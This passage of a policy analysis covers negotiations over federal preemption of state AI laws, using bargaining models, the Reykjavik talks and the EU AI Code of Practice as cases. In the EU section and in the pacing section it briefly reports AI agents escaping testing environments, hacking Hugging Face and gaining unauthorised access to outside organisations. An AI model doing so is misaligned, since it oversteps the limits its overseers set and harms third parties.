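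Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a floor speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, who wrote the Senate text, voted to remove it. Once the compromise collapsed, no senator gained anything by defending the ban. The rest of the bill did not depend on the ban and became law on 4 July.

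### The June 2026 offer

The White House later offered more in return for preemption. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026) noted in March that the administration had failed twice to pass preemption by attaching it to unrelated bills, and planned to add it to a package of child-safety bills instead. By June the White House was negotiating directly with Blackburn. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it would support three measures in return for overriding some state AI laws: the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would regulate how online platforms treat children; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and image; and a set of age-verification requirements.

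The preemption was also better matched to the federal rules that would replace state laws. Blackburn's office described it as limited by subject, which Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* explains as displacing only state AI laws on the topics the package covered. California's and New York's frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk, so on this description they should have survived. But Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House factions disagreed about how broad the override should be, and a broader one could have displaced the frontier laws in return for rules on other subjects.

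The scoring table has no row for child safety. Suppose we add one, and a legislator values the three child-safety and deepfake measures at 4 points. Combined with permanent preemption, they score +1, so under the reservation test the legislator should accept the package, even though it contains no safety commitment about frontier models. A legislator whose main concern is children could reasonably take this deal, but one who entered the talks because of frontier risk would have given up frontier safety commitments for a different cause.

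Nobody in the White House's talks seems to have been responsible for defending frontier AI safety rules. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports that the White House met four advocacy groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, and separately met companies said to include Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. None of the four groups works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, while Google, Meta and xAI all build frontier models.

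Even the child-safety side of the bargain was weakened in drafting. The central provision of the Senate's KOSA is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from design features such as endless scrolling. The House version kept the KOSA name but left the duty out. Blackburn treated the duty as an essential term because she thought the law needed it to have any real force, according to The Washington Times (2026). It was also unclear which state laws would remain. In its March framework, the White House had promised to spare "generally applicable" state laws protecting children. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, this might protect only general laws that happen to reach AI, and leave laws written specifically about AI and children open to preemption. Blackburn's own draft bill would have kept any state law that protected minors better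 than the federal one.

Child-safety campaigners had mixed reactions. The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* reported that groups largely trusted Blackburn to get a good package, while Axios reported that advocacy groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. The two reports may reflect different groups, since The Daily Signal focused on those the White House had briefed. Some supporters of preemption also disliked the deal. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, called it a trade of free expression online for free markets.

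Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office on 20 July but did not endorse the package. In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) describes conflicting news reports about Cruz. Politico reported doubts about the package's chances in the Senate, while Punchbowl News later reported that Cruz would back it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic path. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act alone by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, citing free speech, although he had voted for the bill in committee that summer.

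Blackburn insisted on keeping the duty of care, and no law passed. Disagreement over the duty was a main reason the House and Senate versions continued to differ. Two other causes contributed to the failure: the president never committed, and the two senators had distrusted each other since 2025. The Senate had passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 as part of a 2024 package that failed in the House, so lack of Senate support was not the obstacle.

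### Values people refuse to trade

Some people refuse a trade because they think the thing at stake should not have a price. Psychologists call such things sacred values, whether or not religion is involved. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people responded to proposals to put a price on sacred values with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", an urge to reaffirm their own commitment. Laboratory studies of this kind mostly used American students and invented situations. Some researchers concluded from them that many such values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people give way when the price is high enough.

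Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people with far more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students; half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises on offer, but 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students ruled them out no matter how much their people would benefit. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists.

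Each participant read one of three hypothetical peace deals, assigned at random. The first asked for a painful compromise in exchange for peace. For example, settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added a benefit, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third had no added benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred, such as the Palestinians' claim to a right of return.

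The added benefit softened opposition among people who merely had a strong preference, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent resistance. The symbolic concession calmed the absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among Palestinian students and the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters among settlers. Participants were no more confident that the deal would work, so the concession seems to have mattered in itself.

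The deals were hypothetical and the setting was a violent conflict over land, so these results are weak evidence about senators or companies. They do suggest that when a larger offer makes the other side angrier, the negotiator should stop adding money and look for a comparable moral concession. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare may have been partly a refusal to trade a moral commitment for money. A government that wants testing powers from a developer with such scruples might do better to accept limits on its own use of the models than to offer larger contracts.

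An essential term can look like a sacred value to the other side, but officials should hold it for reasons that evidence can change. If a cheaper method of detecting dangerous models made pre-release testing unnecessary, officials should drop testing from their list of essential terms, whereas someone who held testing sacred would keep it.

### When refusing leaves no rule

People who refuse to trade away any safety term may end up with no safety rule. SB 1047 went further than SB 53 and did not become law. In a related warning about the 2025 talks, the R Street Institute said that ever-longer lists of exemptions often end with no law. The presidential veto adds to this risk in Washington. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that their bills must still get past an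 administration that prefers a light touch.

The worked example shows roughly how strong this objection is. Suppose officials can have the voluntary-testing package now, at +2, or hold out for mandatory testing, at +6, and get nothing if they fail. Holding out is better on average if its chance of success is above one in three. If the package includes the liability shield, it is worth only +1, and a chance above one in six is enough. Neither threshold is high, but a negotiator facing a hostile president might not reach it.

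The calculation assumes that the diluted package is better than nothing, and whether it is depends mostly on preemption. Because state laws stay in force when federal talks fail, a weak federal law that overrides them can leave less protection than failure would. The voluntary-testing package's value to the government falls below zero if preemption lowers it by 6 points instead of 3, and officials should then refuse the package whatever their chances of getting something better.

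Officials have much less reason to refuse a weak federal testing law if it leaves state protections in place, since a later Congress can strengthen it. The law may still reduce the pressure to pass anything stronger.

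## Settling issues together, in parallel or in turn

Officials who have chosen which issues to link and which terms to protect still have to decide whether to negotiate all the issues as one package, reach separate agreements in parallel, or settle the issues one after another. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) compares these three procedures in a mathematical model and finds that the single package is best for both parties.

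In the worked example, whether the parties reach a deal depends on the procedure. With both reservation points at zero, neither mandatory testing nor permanent preemption passes alone, so separate tracks would fail on both. Taking the issues in turn would fail at the first one, unless the side that concedes first trusts the other to concede next. Where the parties could also settle each issue separately, the model shows how much a package adds and who gets the gain.

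### Two issues and two rounds

Fatima and colleagues treat each issue as a pie that two parties divide. The parties take turns proposing a division, and the pie shrinks each time one of them rejects an offer. If they reach the deadline without agreeing, both get nothing. Each party values a deal by multiplying its share of each issue by the weight it puts on that issue, then adding up the results.

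Suppose officials and a developer are negotiating the length of testing and the breadth of preemption. Officials give testing a weight of 3 and preemption a weight of 1, and the developer does the reverse. Officials write the first draft, there are two rounds, and each round of delay halves the value of everything (a discount factor of 0.5).

On a separate track for testing, the developer could reject the first draft and write the last one. Officials would then have to choose between that draft and nothing, so the developer could take all of the issue's remaining value, which is half the original. To avoid this, officials must offer the developer half of the issue at the start. The same reasoning applies to preemption, so each side ends up with half of each issue, worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

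In a package, the developer could again wait and take everything that was left, which would be worth ½ × (1 + 3) = 2 to it. Officials must therefore offer it a package worth 2. They give up the least by conceding two-thirds of preemption, which is worth 2 to the developer. Officials keep all of testing and a third of preemption, worth 3 + ⅓ ≈ 3.33 to them.

If the parties take the issues in turn, with two rounds for each, the second issue has lost half its value by the time they start on it. Each side gets half of the first issue and a quarter of the second's original value.

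| Procedure | Officials | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| One package | 3.33 | 2 |
| Separate tracks | 2 | 2 |
| In turn, testing first | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| In turn, preemption first | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Because officials wrote the draft, they take the package's entire gain of 1.33 points, and the developer does no better than it would on separate tracks. A neutral drafter could have given each side all of the issue it cares about more, which is worth 3 points to each. Compared with that draft, the officials' version gives them a third of a point more and the developer a full point less. A party that expects the other side to write the text therefore has good reason to ask for a draft from a mediator or nonpartisan staff.

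A third round changes how the gains are divided, because the developer would write the second draft, between the officials' first and last. Both sides would do better with a package, which would give officials 3.44 and the developer 1.67, than with separate tracks, which would give them 3 and 1. The developer gets a share of the gains because its own draft could also trade testing for preemption. That draft would be worth 1.67 to the developer, so officials have to offer the developer the same amount in the first draft. Opponents have similar leverage when they can rewrite the whole bargain in committee, but none when there is only a single vote on the sponsors' text.

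### What the result depends on

A party drafting a package can propose anything it could have proposed on separate tracks, and can also trade one issue for another. In a three-issue example from Fatima and colleagues, the first mover gets 3.75 when the parties settle two issues together and the third separately, and 5.125 when they package all three. The other side gets 0.875 either way. Separate parallel tracks are better than settling issues one after another, because nobody has to wait while an issue loses value.

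The package deal still does better when neither side knows the other's weights. Each party has a list of the sets of weights the other might have, with a probability for each, and learns from rejected offers. If the list has three entries, agreement may take until the fifth round. On a sequential agenda, each new issue could take that long.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI legislation badly. It assumes that every issue is ready for negotiation on the first day, and that both sides know the deadline and how quickly delay destroys value. Most importantly, it assumes that any division of an issue is at least as good as no deal for both parties, so adding an issue can never prevent agreement on the package, whereas adding the liability shield in the worked example can.

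Packages also take longer to assemble, since more people have to agree to more text. Suppose this adds one round. The officials' 3.33 falls to 1.67, less than the 2 they would have had from separate tracks, and the developer's 2 falls to 1. With these weights, officials should wait for a package only if the delay destroys less than 40% of its value. The developer should not wait at all, because officials keep the gain from linking the issues.

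### Models with other assumptions

Fershtman (1990), in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, studied parties that settle two issues in a fixed order and disagree about which matters more. The parties know everything about each other and face no deadline. The order affects who gains, and the result can be inefficient. Each side has an agenda it prefers, which explains why negotiators argue about what to discuss first. In the example above, either side gains half a point by having its priority issue settled first. These findings are a reason for caution about settling issues in sequence, and they are consistent with the claim that a package is better.

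*Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (Inderst, 2000) is also closer to Fatima and colleagues than it may first appear. The parties choose the agenda as they bargain, again with full information and no deadline, and the issues are independent. As Fatima and colleagues summarise the result, the package is still best, but each procedure has several equilibria (outcomes from which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone), so a negotiator cannot tell from the theory which one to expect.

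The more direct challenge comes from *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?* (Lang and Rosenthal, 2001). In its model, parties with perfect information take turns making offers, which may cover only some of the issues. Lang and Rosenthal conclude that such partial offers can make sense in realistic settings, and that requiring every offer to cover every issue may harm one or both sides. A negotiator can accept this and still prefer to end with a package, but forbidding offers on part of it would be a mistake.

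Fatima and colleagues discuss two other models that relax assumptions that matter for AI. Busch and Horstmann assumed that one issue becomes available later than the other, and found that the parties may disagree about the best agenda. Lawmakers face a similar delay when they are ready to write a preemption clause before any agency knows how to test a new kind of model. Bac and Raff assumed that one party does not know how patient the other is, and found that settling issues in turn is sometimes best. Legislators are in that position if they can't tell how much regulatory uncertainty costs a developer, and settling a minor issue first might give them some idea.

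Experiments broadly favour discussing issues together. In *Negotiation in Small Groups* (1989), Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman found that groups did better with a package agenda than with a sequential one. Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993) found that groups that considered issues together learned more about one another's priorities and reached better joint results than groups that took them one at a time. Short exercises like these support the claim that trading across issues creates value, but they can't show whether a package is worth months of delay.

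### Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed

Negotiators often discuss issues one at a time but make no agreement binding until they have settled them all. Diplomats express this rule as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Suppose officials provisionally accept permanent preemption in March, losing 3 points, and the parties turn to testing in April. If the developer then refuses mandatory testing, the March concession lapses. Without the rule, the developer would keep its 7 points from preemption and have no reason to accept testing, which would lose it 4.

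The rule lets specialists draft each part separately while their leaders can still trade across the whole. It also lets a party revise an earlier concession to get past a difficult last issue. But one small dispute can hold up everything else, and a party can reopen a settled issue to demand another concession for it. Meanwhile, the public gets none of the protections negotiators have already worked out.

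An early partial agreement brings some of those protections into force sooner, but it can use up concessions that officials need later. In the worked example, incident reporting with three-year preemption is worth 2 points to each side, so both would sign it as a first step. Officials could then propose adding mandatory testing and making preemption permanent. That second step is worth 4 more points to them but nothing to the developer, which loses 4 from testing and gains 4 from permanent preemption. If the parties had negotiated everything at once, the same final package would have put the developer 2 points ahead of no deal. Officials who want a first step should therefore check what it would leave them to offer for the second.

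Deadlines affect who gains as well as whether talks finish. With the same discount factor of 0.5, a drafter with only one round takes the whole issue, because refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The first drafter gets half with two rounds, three-quarters with three, and five-eighths with four, and the share approaches two-thirds as the number of rounds grows. A close deadline therefore gives great power to whoever writes the last draft before it.

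That power depends on both sides losing if the deadline passes. Senate Democrats can let the lame-duck session end and write the next draft themselves, which leaves them with much more than the zero payoff in the model.

### The missile package at Reykjavik

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both a package deal and separate deals on nuclear weapons within five months. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed intermediate-range missiles, long-range strategic weapons, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile defence. The Soviet side linked all three. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, that linkage and the continuation of SDI had already prevented significant progress in the year before the summit.

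The two leaders came close to a deal on intermediate-range missiles. A Soviet statement reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* says that they agreed to remove all of these missiles from Europe within five years and to keep 100 warheads each outside Europe. But the summit broke down over SDI, and the two sides left without a missile deal. Days later, a Soviet spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact* insisted that "we cannot divide this package".

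The Soviet leadership divided the package in February 1987. Early that month, a visiting group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, told a Soviet marshal that the talks could not advance as a package. On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, sent a memorandum urging separation. He argued mostly from American politics, as the National Security Archive (2019) notes. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had under two years left in office, and Yakovlev thought only a major initiative might produce an agreement in that time. He also wanted good news for European opinion because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing.

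At the Politburo meeting the next day, Andrei Gromyko suggested removing the SS-20s, the main Soviet intermediate-range missiles, from the package. He called this a step backwards but thought it could bring a partial agreement, according to minutes published by the National Security Archive.

Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. The Soviet Union would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles without delay, but would still link cuts in strategic weapons to keeping weapons out of space. The Soviet statement added that Americans had often promised an easy agreement once the missiles were out of the package, and invited them to prove it. On 3 March, Reagan welcomed the removal of "a serious obstacle" (Reagan Library, 1987).

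American officials said that about a dozen issues still divided the two sides after the separation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obstacles to Missile Pact Remain*. The Soviet side then tried to separate another issue by moving shorter-range missiles into their own talks. Reagan objected in another statement held by the Reagan Library, arguing that a treaty on longer-range missiles would not be effective without limits on shorter-range ones. The two issues were linked in substance, because a country that gave up its longer-range missiles could use shorter-range ones to threaten many of the same targets.

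In April, Gorbachev agreed to include the shorter-range missiles, accepted the American demand for equal limits and offered stricter inspections than the United States was ready for. The Soviet Union also gave up 239 new Oka missiles, although it said their range was only 400 kilometres. The leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

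These concessions make it hard to say how much of the success came from separating the issues. The best evidence that separation helped is that the talks had been stuck and moved quickly afterwards. Separation worked because both sides wanted the missile treaty even without a deal on SDI. The model's case for a package did not apply, because the two governments had found no limit on SDI that both would accept, and none of the other concessions had made up for the lack of one.

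Separating the issues also hurt Moscow. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1988, before Reagan left office, that would halve strategic weapons. But in October 1987 the two governments were still arguing about how long each would promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. They signed the strategic arms treaty only in 1991. By then the Soviet side had long since made one of the concessions it might have traded for limits on SDI.

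A stalled AI bill could follow the same route if part of it would pass by itself. On the worked example's scores, mandatory testing would not pass by itself. The security of model weights is a better candidate because the two sides may already be close on it. But removing the easiest issue makes the rest of the package harder to agree on.

### The EU code in three chapters

The European Union let companies accept its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in parts. The code, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary and sets out one recognised way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It has separately written chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

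The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. On 31 July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that Meta refused to sign any of the code.

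The Commission also tied the benefits of signing to each chapter separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that leaves out a chapter loses the easier way of showing compliance on that subject but not on the others. Companies that don't sign the code at all have to show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and model access. Signatories were also expected to face smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

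This arrangement ruled out logrolling. A company could not accept stricter safety measures in return for easier copyright rules, and the Commission could not use xAI's interest in the safety chapter to get it to sign the copyright chapter. But it also meant that a dispute about copyright could not hold up safety commitments. If the code had been all or nothing, xAI might have signed all of it or, like Meta, none of it.

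Letting parties choose which parts of a deal to accept worked badly in the 1998 Asia-Pacific trade talks that Davis studied. The EU took less risk in making chapters optional because the Act's duties bind every provider that offers models in Europe, whether or not it signs. A company that refuses a chapter must still meet the underlying obligation, but it has to prove compliance another way. A voluntary American accord with optional chapters would have no such law behind it.

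The signatures were also fairly easy to give, because companies can withdraw at any time and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules, promised not to treat incomplete implementation straight after signing as a breach. Stronger pressure came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two days before the Commission gained these powers, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on OpenAI's public account of how it was following the code.

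The first test of those powers involved two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

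By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Signing every chapter thus gave the two companies a simpler way to show compliance but no immunity from investigation. The hacks prompted the inquiry, so it can't show whether xAI or Meta gained or lost by signing less.

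Some of the bargain's terms were also still open after companies signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, more than a year after the first signatures, explains how companies should interpret one commitment in the safety chapter. It deals with who inside a company oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks the work.

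The White House accord of September 2026 took the opposite approach, with a single four-point text. Meta and xAI both signed it, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta had refused the whole EU code, and xAI had refused two-thirds of its chapters. The American text was much narrower, and no regulator could fine a company for breaking it. These differences may be a better explanation for the longer list of frontier developers than the use of a single text.

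## Making both sides keep the bargain

The White House accord carries no fines, so its signatories will keep it only while they see a reason to. A statute can add penalties, but a law that trades preemption for testing still has a timing problem. Developers benefit from preemption as soon as it takes effect, while testing and incident reporting have to continue for years, through changes of management, president and Congress.

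### Delivery at different times

With both reservation points at zero, the best package in the worked example was mandatory testing, incident reporting and permanent preemption. The developer gains 7 points from preemption and loses 5 from testing and reporting, for a net gain of 2. Once Congress has overridden the state laws, the developer already has its 7 points, and only the 5-point loss remains. It will keep testing and reporting only if it would lose more than 5 points by stopping.

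The government can renege too. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the override and leave the testing duties in force, which would put the developer at −5. Executive promises are even weaker, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's order on AI.

These doubts can prevent a deal. The package is worth signing for the developer only if it thinks the chance that Congress will repeal the override soon after passing it is below about 29% (two in seven). Officials lose 3 points by granting preemption and gain 9 only if the developer complies. If they have no better alternative, they could accept up to a two-in-three chance that the developer defaults. If they expect +4 from walking away, they should refuse if that chance is above two in nine.

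### Drafting against default

Drafters can reduce the problem by delivering the concession in instalments, each worth more to the developer than it would save by not complying for the next period. Suppose both sides expect the law to last five years, so that the developer loses 1 point a year from the duties and gains 1.4 from preemption. A developer that stops complying, and loses preemption as a result, saves 1 point a year but gives up 1.4. Instalments would not be enough with three-year preemption, which is worth 3 points to the developer, while the duties take away 5. Fines or the prospect of a harsher law would have to make up the other 2.

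The most direct clause delays the concession. The override might begin only when the Commerce Secretary certifies that testing rules are in force and that a developer has complied with them for a year. However, a Secretary who wants preemption can certify a weak programme, and one who dislikes it can withhold the certificate indefinitely. A long qualifying period also makes the concession less valuable. If the developer discounts the future by 10% a year and starts testing at once, a wait of a little over three years reduces the present value of the 7 points it gains to less than the 5 it gives up.

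A second kind of clause protects only the companies that comply. States could not enforce their own rules against a developer "during any period in which" it met the federal ones. American copyright law similarly shields online platforms from damages over what their users post if, among other conditions, the platforms remove infringing material when notified. A company that breaches the rules loses its own protection without affecting anyone else's. But losing protection deters a company only as much as the state law it would then face, and a state that has not enforced its AI law for four years may have no staff left who know how. A breach is also hard to define. Judges will be reluctant to find one if a single late report forfeits all protection, but if only a "material" failure counts, companies will go to court over what "material" means.

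Sunset clauses end the concession on a set date unless Congress renews it. A developer that wants renewal has to show legislators a record of compliance. But a temporary concession is worth less to a developer. The one in the example values a three-year override at 3 points and a permanent one at 7. The deadline also gives leverage to anyone who would rather see the law lapse. If testing and preemption expire together, and the remaining state laws are weak by then, developers may be happy to let both lapse. Renewal can also become routine or lead to new bargaining, as it has with the fees drug companies pay for federal reviews.

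Automatic reversal ends the concession if a stated event occurs, such as a missed deadline for testing rules or a cut in the testing agency's budget. A court ruling is another important trigger, because many statutes include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. In a package deal, that could leave preemption in force without the testing duty. A clause making the two inseverable removes a developer's motive to challenge the testing duty, but it also gives opponents of preemption a reason to challenge it, in the hope of bringing down both.

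Triggers should rest on facts that are hard to dispute, because a trigger that depends on judgement invites argument about whether it was validly used. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let a participating state restore United Nations sanctions without a vote that others could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Congress also cannot reserve the right to cancel the concession by its own vote alone, because the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983.

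All these clauses depend on someone noticing a breach. Outside auditors can do it, but they have a motive to please whoever hires them. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution. Re-checking an AI audit would be harder because it has no measurement as simple as smokestack emissions. Even so, the experiment is a reason to go further than California's SB 813, which bars fees that depend on the result but lets the audited company pay.

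Government inspectors avoid the conflict of interest but need funding every year. A later Congress that dislikes testing can cut the agency's budget without repealing the testing law. Who gains from the cut depends on what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's June proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so cutting CAISI's budget far enough would end the tests. If the release had to wait instead, developers would lobby to fund the agency. They would have a fair complaint if Congress cut the budget to block releases, so a drafter might allow release after a second, longer deadline. Fees from developers would protect the budget but make the agency dependent on the companies it inspects.

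### Punishing one breach everywhere

Governments and developers deal with each other on many subjects, and a government could respond to one breach by withdrawing cooperation on all of them. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed when a similar threat helps companies that compete in several markets. The threat of a price war in every market can let them keep prices high in a market where they would otherwise undercut one another.

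The same calculation works for promises to a government. Suppose a developer has two deals with an agency, each of which ends for good if the developer breaks it. (The points here are separate from the scoring table.) Breaking the testing deal would save it 6 points once, and keeping the deal going is worth 1 point a year. Breaking the reporting deal would save 3 points, and keeping it is worth 2 a year. The developer values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, so a benefit of *b* a year, starting next year, is worth

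*bδ* / (1 − *δ*)

With *δ* = 0.8, this is 4*b*. On its own, the future of the testing deal is worth 4 points, less than the 6 the developer could save by cheating, so it cheats. The future of the reporting deal is worth 8 points, more than the 3 it could save, so it complies. If instead a breach of either deal ends both, the developer would lose 12 points whichever deal it broke. Its best way of cheating is then to break both at once, but that saves only 9 points, so it does better to keep both. Linking the deals works here because the reporting deal had 5 points of enforcement to spare and the testing deal was short by only 2.

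Linking two identical deals achieves nothing in this model, because it doubles both the temptation to cheat and the loss from cheating. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *On Interdependent Supergames* (1999) added that linking identical deals still helps if each further loss hurts more than the one before. A developer might cope with losing either a government contract or its legal protection, but be in serious trouble if it lost both.

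Linkage can also bring down a deal that would have survived by itself.

| Value of next year relative to this year (*δ*) | Separate deals | Linked deals |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.86 | Developer keeps both | Developer keeps both |
| 0.75 to 0.86 | Keeps reporting only | Keeps both |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Keeps reporting only | Keeps neither |
| Below 0.60 | Keeps neither | Keeps neither |

In the third row, the developer is too impatient for the linked threat to work, and the public loses incident reports it would otherwise have had. A developer may be impatient because it is short of cash, or because it expects the next administration to end the arrangement regardless of how the developer behaves.

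Honest mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose each deal has a 5% chance every year of collapsing over an accident or a disputed test result. Two linked deals then both survive the year about 90% of the time. This lowers the effective discount factor of a developer with *δ* = 0.8 to about 0.72, which is below the 0.75 needed for the linked threat to deter cheating, so the developer cheats on both deals.

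Linked punishment therefore suits a long relationship in which one deal is clearly valuable to the developer and breaches are easy to verify. Where breaches are hard to verify, a temporary suspension that ends when the developer corrects the problem is safer than a permanent break. Either way, officials should withdraw only benefits they gave the developer. If a government responded to a late incident report by ending its tests of the developer's models, it would harm the public.

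Officials also have to be willing to carry out the threat. A government that relies on a developer's models will find it hard to break off all cooperation at once, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer may be willing to slow down only if its competitors do. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in July (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace their work.

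Suppose each developer gets 3 points if all of them wait 60 days before using a much stronger model in research, and 1 point if none do. A developer that waits while the others go ahead gets 0, and one that goes ahead while the others wait gets 4. Going ahead earns 1 point more whatever the others do, so everyone goes ahead and gets 1 instead of 3. A promise to wait "if our competitors do" doesn't help unless it is enforced. A penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the promise would be enough.

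The problem is easier if a solitary lead is worth only 2, perhaps because customers and regulators would punish a company that broke ranks. A company should then wait if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will wait is above one half. With five rivals, each 90% likely to wait, that chance is 59%. If each is 85% likely to wait, it falls to 44%, and the company should go ahead even though it thinks each rival will probably wait. Monitoring that raises confidence in each rival by a few percentage points can therefore be very valuable.

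This reasoning helps explain "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading developers published on 28 July 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the aim was to be able to slow down if necessary. Employees cannot commit their companies, but Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Their endorsement suggests that these two companies would resist a pacing rule less if it bound everyone than if it bound only them.

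Conditional promises can also break down. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt such a clause, one such release can lead all of them to loosen their rules. The clause is safer if an outside body decides whether the condition has been met and the clause permits only a specified, limited change.

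Companies that agree with one another to delay releasing products also risk violating antitrust law, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Companies have more freedom to write common safety standards or share information about vulnerabilities, since those activities need not limit what anyone sells or when.

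Companies can lawfully reach a common pace in several ways. They may jointly lobby for a law, and a law that imposed the wait would remove most of the antitrust risk and the temptation to go ahead alone. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Informal White House approval would protect them much less, because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust suits.

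### The record of earlier pledges

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments faced no penalty for breaking them, and nobody had to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the original fifteen signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

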